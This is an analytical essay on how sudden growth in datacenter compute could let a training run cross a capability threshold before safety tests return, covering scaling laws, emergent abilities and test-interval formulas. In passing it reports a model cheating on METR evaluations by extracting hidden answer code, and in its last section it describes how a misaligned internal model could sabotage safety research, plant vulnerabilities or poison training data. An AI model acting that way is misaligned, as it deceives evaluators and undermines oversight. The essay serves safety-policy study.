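The capacity of a site is not the amount of compute that goes into a model. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- A company's *total compute* is the capacity of all the chips it can use at a given time, whether it owns or rents them.
- A run's *share* is the part of that capacity working on one model.
- A run's *accumulated compute* is the number of operations those chips have completed since the run began. When the run ends, this is the model's training compute.

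A training run's accumulated compute is the product of the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length. Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and trains a model on 250,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a common training precision, and the run achieves 40% of that. The run's accumulated compute is 250,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 9 × 10^26 operations.

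Now a second site of a million H100-equivalents opens, and the developer gives all of it to the next run. This doubles the developer's total capacity and quadruples the capacity used for the training run, from 250,000 H100-equivalents to a million. The new run's accumulated compute still starts at zero, so it matches the old model's on day 25 and reaches four times as much on day 100.

If the last run took *T* days and the new run has *M* times the share, the new run reaches *k* times the old model's training compute on day *kT*/*M*. The next table assumes that the last run took 100 days and that training methods stay the same.

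| Rise in the run's share | Day it passes the old model | Day it reaches 4× | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 50 | 200 | 1.8× | 3.6× |
| 4× | 25 | 100 | 3.6× | 7.2× |
| 8× | 12.5 | 50 | 7.2× | 14.4× |

Training compute therefore rises steadily after a sudden increase in chips. With double the share, even after six months a run does not reach the fourfold increase in effective compute set in Anthropic's first policy. With four times the share, it passes that mark within six months but falls just short in three. With eight times the share, it takes 50 days. If better methods also make the new run 1.5 times as efficient, it reaches the mark a third sooner in each case.

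So the premise holds for pretraining when a run's share rises about fourfold or more, or a little over twofold if the interval is six months. An ordinary doubling of a site can't produce a fourfold rise by itself, but it can if the company also changes how it divides its chips, as in the example.

### What smooths a step and what sharpens it

Staged delivery does the most to make a jump in capacity more gradual. In August 2026, Epoch AI projected that a third building would take Colossus 2 from 1,112,000 to 1,824,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027. By late November, Epoch AI put the site at 1,475,000, about halfway through the projected increase, so the new capacity appears to be arriving in parts rather than all at once.

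Customers use much of the remaining capacity. Anthropic said the capacity at Colossus 1 would go directly to serving its subscribers. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the Fairwater sites support OpenAI, Microsoft's superintelligence team and its Copilot products, so no single training run is likely to get all of a new building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's chips stay in use for several years, because OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts. As the stock of older chips grows, each new site adds a smaller percentage to the total.

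A developer may also use extra chips to finish sooner instead of training a bigger model. With eight times the chips, a 100-day run takes about 13 days and uses the same training compute. If a policy schedules tests by calendar date, the developer could complete several such runs between tests, using lessons from each run to improve the next.

Training across several sites can both reduce and cause sudden jumps in the size of a run. Once a developer can spread a run over a whole network, a new building adds only a fraction to the available chips. But linking existing sites creates a jump without any new chips. Microsoft has connected its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites so that they can train models together, and it expects jobs to take weeks instead of several months. At the latest estimates, a run using both sites would have 58% more chips than one confined to Atlanta. By October 2025, Claude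 ran on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in three states, according to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). About half of them were in Indiana.

New chip generations make jumps in training capacity sharper. Nvidia's GB300 systems train models up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems at the same scale, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. CoreWeave installed its first GB300 racks only about seven months after its first GB200 racks, according to Tom's Hardware, and had a rack of the following generation, Rubin, running in June 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026).

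Counting in H100-equivalents can miss part of this gain. Colossus 2 received 110,000 GB200 units and then 110,000 GB300 units, and Epoch AI counted each block as 278,000 H100-equivalents because it compares chips on only one kind of arithmetic. If the million H100-equivalents in the earlier example were GB300s and the old run had used GB200s, the fourfold increase could effectively be as large as 6.4-fold.

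Power figures can understate an increase in compute when newer buildings hold more efficient chips. Epoch AI expects this in Wisconsin, where the planned expansion would roughly triple the site's power but quintuple its compute.

The most sudden increase in a training run's size may come from reassigning existing chips. A company that raises its main run's share of its chips from 20% to 80% quadruples the chips on that run, possibly within days. Serving fewer users is expensive, which limits how often this will happen, but a company can also take back chips it has rented out. SpaceX has leased Anthropic about 325,000 chips across the two Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. After an initial three months, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told investors that it could move the capacity back to its own projects if needed. The lease limits how much xAI can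 expand its own runs while it lasts, but ending it would allow a large increase at 90 days' notice.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

How quickly a compute step can matter depends on what the developer does with it.

Pretraining is the slowest use of new datacenter capacity. It needs many chips in constant communication, and the new model is trained from scratch, so early in the run it is weaker than the model it will replace. In mid-2026, SpaceX was training Grok-5 at Colossus 2 while the site doubled in size.

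Reinforcement learning can start from a finished model, and much of its compute goes into generating that model's attempts at tasks. Separate groups of chips can generate these attempts with less communication than pretraining requires, so a site can contribute before its whole network is ready. Because the run starts at the last model's level, any improvement takes it beyond what staff have tested, whereas a pretraining run on four times the chips spends its first 25 days reaching the same level.

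A developer can use new chips for *inference*, which means running a finished model, without any further training. It can run more copies of the model or let each copy reason for longer. If each copy occupies eight chips, 200,000 more chips can run 25,000 more copies as soon as the chips are working. SpaceX cites longer reasoning as one motive for building capacity, saying the reasoning models of 2024 showed that more computation during inference leads directly to better answers.

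A training run has to accumulate compute from zero, but new chips increase inference capacity proportionally as soon as they come online. Anthropic's announcement of the Colossus lease is a small commercial example. That same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits of its coding tool without changing the model, and attributed the increase to this and other recent deals.

The second premise is therefore easiest to satisfy with inference and hardest with pretraining. The third premise covers whether more copies or longer reasoning could make a model cross a capability threshold.

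### Steady growth across the industry, uneven runs within a company

Sudden jumps in compute barely show on a chart of the whole industry. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips account for most of the difference.

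The curve is smooth because different companies set the record at different times. From August 2024 to May 2026, the record rose in eight steps, from 80,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents, and sites of Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held it at some point. According to Epoch AI's dated list, one step doubled the record and the other seven raised it by 50% or less. Capacity at each company's own sites grew much less smoothly, staying flat for months and then jumping when a new block was added.

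Estimates for individual training runs are even rougher. *Power & grid demand*, a page built on the same group's data, gives estimates for the largest models up to 2025. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about ten times as many. At that rate, the industry's largest run grew a little over fourfold a year, though this is only a rough guide because it relies on two data points.

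OpenAI's training runs got smaller over part of the same period, even though its total compute was growing. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 4 × 10^26 operations in early 2025. GPT-5, released that August, took about 6 × 10^25, less than a sixth as many.

This unevenness matters because a policy that counts multiples of training compute usually counts them from the last tested model. After a small run, a developer can increase training compute sixfold without a new datacenter, just by returning to the size of an earlier run. Part of that increase covers a range of compute the developer has already tested, so its older, larger model gives some idea of what to expect.

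### How far ahead a step is visible

Outsiders can identify a large site a year or more before it opens. Cooling equipment is hard to hide from satellites, and permits often state a site's planned power. The Wisconsin expansion was visible as levelled ground in May 2026, two years before its projected opening. In July 2026, another OpenAI site in Texas had no computers running but was on course to reach about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). Satellite images and permits now provide some of the information that officials would have received under the US cluster-reporting rule. The public record is incomplete, however, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its data covered 44% of the world's AI compute.

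Epoch AI's forecasts have been two to four months too early. In late 2025, it expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Total power is 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power, so the later estimates have New Carlisle reaching a gigawatt of total power in about March, Colossus 2 in about June and Abilene in about November. Someone planning tests around the original dates would have been ready early, which is safer than being ready late.

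It is much harder to tell who will use a site and for what. Satellite images can't show whether a hall of chips is serving subscribers or training a new model. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then sent that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took up the adjacent site. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, and two years later Anthropic was using all of it.

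## Whether more compute makes capability jump

The argument's third premise requires only ordinary improvement in a model already close to a capability threshold, which is hard to deny. A stronger claim is that ability sometimes jumps as models grow. If so, testing the current model gives little warning about what the next one can do.

### Scaling laws

A model's loss, or prediction error, falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers call the curves that describe this *scaling laws*. A common form is

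L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Kaplan and colleagues, who published an influential set of these laws in 2020, found an α of about 0.05. With that value, and ignoring E, each fourfold rise in compute cuts loss by about 7%.

A model's abilities are harder to predict than its overall loss. Developers can predict overall loss before training, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that such extrapolation fails for individual abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, links new capabilities to particular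 levels of loss. Neither claim establishes how steeply a given dangerous ability rises as loss falls.

### How a smooth gain can look abrupt

Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task with probability 0.90^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99^50, or about 60%. A test that scores only finished tasks will therefore show a large jump, although success on each step has risen by only nine percentage points.

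The difference in compute between the two models depends on how quickly the error rate falls as compute increases. The next table assumes that each fourfold increase in effective compute halves the error rate per step.

| Effective compute | Success per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 4× | 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 16× | 97.5% | 88% | 28% |
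| 64× | 98.75% | 94% | 53% |
| 256× | 99.4% | 97% | 73% |

On this assumption, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% requires a hundredfold increase in effective compute, or about two years of progress at the 9-fold annual rate in Anthropic's example. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase would see the 50-step score rise over several rounds of testing. But if the error rate halves with every doubling of compute instead, a single fourfold increase can raise that score from 8% to 53%.

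The five-step column gives much earlier warning, since a model that fails nearly every long task already completes most short ones. In real tasks, agents also notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they succeed on long tasks more often than this calculation suggests.

A similar calculation applies to inference. If a model succeeds 0.5% of the time and its user can recognise a success, 200 independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one. So a developer that uses a new datacenter to run more copies of a finished model can sometimes get the results of a much stronger one. This works for problems with checkable answers, such as finding an exploitable software flaw. It works less well when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory, or when the attempts all fail for the same reason.

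### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They plotted test scores against training compute for several families of models. On an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition, for instance, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 operations and then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23.

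Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score often creates the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that accuracy and exact match can jump while the probability the model gives each correct piece of text rises smoothly. Schaeffer's group found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores, neither of which gives partial credit. When they instead measured how far GPT-3's arithmetic answers were from the correct ones, the sudden gains became gradual.

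They also found that larger test sets could reveal ability in models that had seemed to have none. This matters for dangerous-capability tests because they are often small. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so testers may record no ability just before the success rate starts to rise steeply.

Schaeffer's argument is stronger on forecasting than on harm. Giving partial credit helps testers predict a dangerous ability, but a user who needs all 50 steps may gain little from a model that gets 45 right. That user still gains suddenly when a model gets all 50 right, even if the partial-credit score rose smoothly.

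Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of computation inside it. This is a clear counterexample to the view that every jump comes from the scoring. It is weaker evidence about the next frontier model, which may already have more than enough layers for the tasks that matter.

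Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss rather than size. They trained models of several sizes, tested them at checkpoints during training, and found that models with the same loss tended to score alike whatever their size. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This pattern also appeared with scoring that gives partial credit. If dangerous abilities behave this way, a developer could watch loss during a run to see when it falls below that of earlier models, but would still have to learn the loss at which each ability begins.

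Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the point at which an ability emerges. They fine-tuned small models on the task of interest, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how the point of emergence moved as they added fine-tuning data, and used this to estimate where it would fall without fine-tuning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the method can predict whether models trained with up to 4 times as much compute will have the ability.

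Anthropic's first policy also used a fourfold interval between tests, so this result is the most useful one in the dispute for setting a test schedule. But fourfold was the most the method achieved, and it is less than the policy's sixfold safety buffer. Applying the method to a weapons threshold would also mean deliberately training models on the dangerous task.

### How accurately researchers can predict scores

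Newer work gives more reason for optimism about predicting performance on ordinary benchmarks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a law that relates benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without first predicting loss, and finds that accuracy scales predictably. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of relevant material in the prompt as a second input. Its law, fitted to versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), generalised well to other models spanning three orders of magnitude in training compute.

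Post-training makes prediction harder, because two models with the same pretraining compute can have quite different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates a boundary, the score that post-trained models at a given level of pretraining compute are unlikely to exceed. The boundary rises smoothly with compute and then levels off. On models outside the fitted data, the share that fell under the boundary differed from the expected share by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignores compute.

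An error of 2.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because ignoring compute altogether added only 1.4 percentage points. A well-calibrated boundary also lets a few models exceed it by any amount, and those are the models that matter for a safety policy.

Jones and colleagues (2025) predicted dangerous behaviour more directly, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions. They held the model fixed and extrapolated from a small number of queries to up to about a thousand times as many. If a behaviour occurs once in a million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of finding it, but ten million queries would produce it about ten times. This kind of forecast suits a developer that uses new capacity to serve more users or run more agents, but it does not predict what a larger model will do.

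### Trends in capability since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general ability to its expected score. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the benchmark score, much as in the 50-step example.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. Progress has come mostly in small increments. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, beat the previous record by 6 points in December 2024. No later record up to June 2026 beat the one before it by more than 3.2 points, or about three months of progress at the newer rate.

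The same data allow a rough check on the effect of compute alone. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of text, so training compute was roughly proportional to size. The models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 115, 125 and 129. Increasing compute about nine times added 10 points, and a further increase of nearly six times added another 3.5. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, each rough doubling in size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters added between 3 and 6 points.

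None of these gains is a jump. In the Llama family, a fourfold rise in compute produced a gain equal to roughly two to six months of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year. These models are older and had little of the reinforcement learning now in use, and an average over many benchmarks could hide a jump in one ability. Still, the results give a rough idea of what a sudden increase in compute might do if the developer changed nothing else.

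In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record from 169 to 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Epoch AI's trend had projected 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so the new score was about five months ahead of the trend. The score could well reflect a further acceleration, but one model at the edge of the forecast interval is not enough to establish that, especially since the uncertainty in a single model's score is often several points.

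METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was just under two hours for the leading models of early 2025.

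*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The per-step calculation helps explain how horizons can grow so fast. Raising a model's chance of success at each step from 90% to 99% raises the number of steps it has an even chance of finishing from about 7 to 69.

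### What changed when the trends broke

Training methods changed more clearly than compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

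The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Biology laboratory work is harder to check automatically, so the 2024 acceleration may be a poor guide to the weapons thresholds.

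The break is hard to date. Epoch AI also fitted a trend in which the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and METR's horizons accelerated by 40% that October. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater use of inference compute all arrived within a few months, so their effects cannot be separated in the data. But a large new pretraining run does not explain the later gains well, because GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5 with an estimated one-sixth or less of GPT-4.5's training compute.

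A second break in trend, in OpenAI's loss figures, is more likely to have involved new compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break in February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offered an ordinary explanation, proposing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used compute it already had in several larger runs. Construction records show that capacity at OpenAI's Abilene campus quadrupled between September 2025 and May 2026, which fits this account, but they do not show which chips trained which model. If gw is right, OpenAI increased its training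 compute and improved its methods at the same time.

METR found no matching break in two broad capability scores, the ECI and its own capability index, according to a research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, and that gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes.

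Capability can also rise while pretraining loss stays about the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A test schedule that measured progress by loss alone would have recorded almost no progress between the two models. Anthropic's first policy allowed loss as a measure of effective compute, so detecting a gain like this one would have depended on the policy's three-month deadline for testing.

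AI-assisted research is the third possible cause. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. The evaluators had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that progress sped up in mid-2026.

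Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that results from the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, with no change in the underlying rate. Results from the internal models rule out a step alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the data as a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which matched the points quite well.

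A one-time jump from a larger model affects the test schedule only until staff have tested that model, but a faster rate of progress means capabilities improve more in every later calendar interval. Both readings remain plausible because there are so few public data points. Both could also be true, since a larger model may have caused the jump while its use inside the company caused the acceleration.

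### Jumps in the model, the score and the risk

A model's score can jump even if its capability hasn't. In an extreme case, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if testers exclude those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The scoring decision alone changed the result about 24-fold, and METR considered none of the figures robust.

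A shortage of hard questions has a similar effect. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a January forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks of that forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite had few tasks that long. The model had probably improved a great deal, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell by how much.

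Real-world risk can lag behind both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result from METR, whose staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

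Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These comparisons are a reason to be cautious about treating a jump in benchmark results as a jump in danger. They are less reassuring where failure has little consequence, since an attacker who can try many times does not need an 80% success rate.

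Risk can also rise without any change in the model or its score when a developer runs more copies, gives them better tools or lets more people use them.

### What each view means for a fixed test interval

If Wei's account holds for a dangerous ability, a clean test does not show that any further increase in compute is safe. The ability might go from absent to dangerous within a fourfold increase, so a safety buffer based on earlier scores would offer little protection. The developer would need to test during the training run, often enough to stop soon after the ability appears.

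On Schaeffer's account, testing at fixed intervals of compute can work, but only with the right test. Suppose the capability threshold is 50% success on the 50-step task, and the alert threshold is 10%. A model just below the alert threshold makes an error on 4.5% of steps, and must cut that to 1.4% to reach the capability threshold. If the error rate halves with every fourfold rise in effective compute, this takes about 11 times the compute, so a developer who tests at every fourfold rise has at least one more chance to catch the model before it crosses. If the error rate halves with every doubling, it takes only 3.3 times the compute, and the model can cross before the next test. The developer could find out which case applies by measuring success on single steps, but not from one score on the whole task.

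When a policy sets the interval between tests in months, the pace of progress matters more than the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly. When METR's time horizon for the best models doubled every seven months, it grew about 1.8-fold between tests six months apart. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it grows about 3.2-fold. To keep progress between tests at the earlier level, a developer would have to cut a six-month interval to about three months, even if no ability appeared suddenly.

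## How a threshold can be crossed between two tests

A simple model shows how the first three premises can together let a training run pass a capability threshold before staff have its test results. The model's figures are illustrative and do not describe any developer's plans.

### A worked example

Suppose the last tested model trained for *T* days, and the new run gains effective compute *r* times as fast. On day *t*, the new run has *rt*/*T* times the old model's effective compute, so a test required at *k* times the old model's level is due on day *kT*/*r*. This is the earlier formula for a run's share of chips, except that *r* also includes the effects of faster chips and better methods.

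A developer could reach *r* = 10 by doubling its capacity, raising the main run's share from 20% to 80%, and using chips that train 1.25 times as fast (2 × 4 × 1.25). If *T* = 90 and *k* = 4, the test is then due on day 4 × 90 / 10 = 36. If testing takes 21 days and training continues meanwhile, the results arrive on day 57, when the run has 57 × 10 / 90 ≈ 6.3 times the old model's effective compute.

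Whether that is too late depends on the safety buffer. If the buffer is sixfold, as in Anthropic's first policy, and the old model only just avoided setting off the alarm, then that model was a factor of six below the capability threshold. The new run would reach the threshold on day 54, three days before the results arrive.

| Speed of the new run (*r*) | Test due at 4× | Run passes 6× | Results arrive | Effective compute by then |
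|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | day 72 | day 108 | day 93 | 5.2× |
| 10 | day 36 | day 54 | day 57 | 6.3× |
| 17 | day 21 | day 31 | day 42 | 8× |
| 30 | day 12 | day 18 | day 33 | 11× |

The third row uses the same chips as the second but adds half a year of improvement in methods. If efficiency triples each year, half a year multiplies it by √3, or about 1.7, which raises *r* from 10 to about 17.

A six-month calendar rule does much worse. If staff finish testing the old model just before the new run starts, the next test comes due around day 182. At *r* = 10, the run passes the threshold on day 54 and finishes on day 90 with 10 times the old model's effective compute. The finished model can then go another three months before its scheduled test.

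### The general condition

For a compute trigger, the results come too late when

*k* + *rd*/*T* > *B*

where *d* is the number of days that testing takes and *B* is the safety buffer. The first term is the growth allowed before the test, and the second is the growth while staff carry it out. If the developer pauses training during the test, the second term disappears.

Rearranged, the formula gives (*B* − *k*)*T*/*r* days for testing. With a fourfold interval, a sixfold buffer and a 90-day run, staff have 45 days at *r* = 4, 18 days at *r* = 10 and 6 days at *r* = 30. A month of testing, roughly what Anthropic later allowed, fits if *r* is at most 6. The original design could therefore handle fairly large increases in compute, but not the largest.

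The formula also gives an upper limit on how late the results can be. They arrive *d* − (*B* − *k*)*T*/*r* days after the crossing, which is always less than *d* when the buffer is larger than the interval. Even with an enormous cluster, a 21-day test leaves the developer unaware of the crossing for less than 21 days, provided staff start the test on time. Under the calendar rule, the developer could remain unaware for months. The formula does not limit how far past the threshold the model gets before the results arrive.

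All this assumes the worst starting point. If the old model had been 12 times below the threshold, the results would have arrived in time in every row of the table. Outsiders can't check the condition if a policy doesn't state the size of its buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for evaluation frequency, partly for this reason.

### How uncertainty changes the dates

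The rate of algorithmic progress is one large unknown. The 3-fold figure matches Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. With halving times in that range, half a year of progress would raise *r* from 10 to somewhere between 13 and 23.

Epoch AI's more recent best guess is 10-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold, *r* rises to about 32, so the test comes due on day 11, and effective compute has reached 11 times the old model's by the time the results arrive. At 50-fold, the test comes due on day 5, and effective compute has reached about 20 times the old model's when the results arrive.

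Efficiency gains may also grow with the size of the run. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If newer methods behave similarly, a developer that estimates *r* from small experiments will underestimate it for a large run. But the experiment used models that are tiny by current standards, so it is weak evidence of how large the error would be.

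The link between compute and ability is harder to pin down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon as a power law:

*H* ∝ *C*^γ

where *H* is the time horizon, *C* is effective compute and γ determines how fast the horizon grows with compute. They checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%.

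OpenAI's compute and the time horizon both grew about 3.3-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress was about 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute therefore grew about 11.5-fold a year. The square root of 11.5 is close to 3.3, so these growth rates imply a γ of about one half.

If γ is one half, a sixfold buffer in compute allows the time horizon to grow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Suppose the capability threshold is 2.4 times the old model's time horizon. The next table shows when the run would cross it for different values of γ, with *r* = 10 and results on day 57.

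| γ | Effective compute needed | Crossing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.4× | day 85 | 28 days early |
| 0.5 | 6× | day 54 | 3 days late |
| 0.6 | 4.5× | day 40 | 17 days late |
| 0.75 | 3.3× | day 30 | 27 days late |

In the last row, the model crosses the threshold before the test is due. Changing γ by 0.1 shifts the crossing by two weeks in one direction and a month in the other, so a buffer that seems large enough when measured in compute may be far too small when measured in ability. The fit covers only two model families, and γ for hacking or biology could lie outside this range.

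A half-trained model may be weaker than its compute suggests, partly because it lacks the later training stages, and this works in the developer's favour. But in 2023 Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if extra post-training, costing less than 1% of the total training cost, would make it dangerous. Someone who stole a checkpoint could also do that extra training.

### Gains that a training-compute trigger misses

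A trigger based on the number of training operations would not have required a test of GPT-5, which used much less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had instead concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A measure of effective compute based on performance could reflect the resulting gain in ability, but staff would first have to run some tests on the new model to find out whether the full tests were due.

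Extra inference involves no training run, so the formula gives no date for a test. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that extra inference can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute suggests. They want developers to disclose what share of internal inference goes to internally deployed models. More efficient inference adds to the effect. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements alone make reaching a given benchmark score about 3 times as efficient each year.

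New tools can also extend what a model can do without further training, which is partly why Anthropic's first policy set a three-month deadline for retesting. Anthropic expected it to be hard to predict what a large collection of models could do together, and a new cluster lets a developer run many more copies of a model.

### The objection from pre-release testing

One objection to the fourth premise is that a late test result harms nobody if the model isn't yet available outside the company. Leading developers test frontier models before release, so a model that crosses a threshold on day 54 still has to go through those tests before the public can use it. A crossing between scheduled tests would then delay the developer but expose nobody to harm.

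For known chemical and biological weapons, the objection is mostly right. In May 2025, Anthropic reasoned that this threat depends on many people having access to a model without working safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request) was a more likely cause of such access than theft. Tests and safeguards at release come early enough to address that risk. Since leading developers already apply safeguards for this threshold, a sudden jump in compute adds little to the danger.

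METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also accepts that pre-release tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a public model and the mass spread of weapons knowledge. But it argues that these tests suit products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. An AI model can harm people who never use it, through internal deployment, theft of its weights or its behaviour during training.

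### Internal deployment

The reply is strongest for the thresholds on automated AI research and misaligned models, where the danger comes largely from use inside the company. A test just before release may come weeks after that use begins. Charnock and colleagues describe how a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of later models. These harms are hypothetical, but some models already have the access needed to cause them. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run for new versions of Codex.

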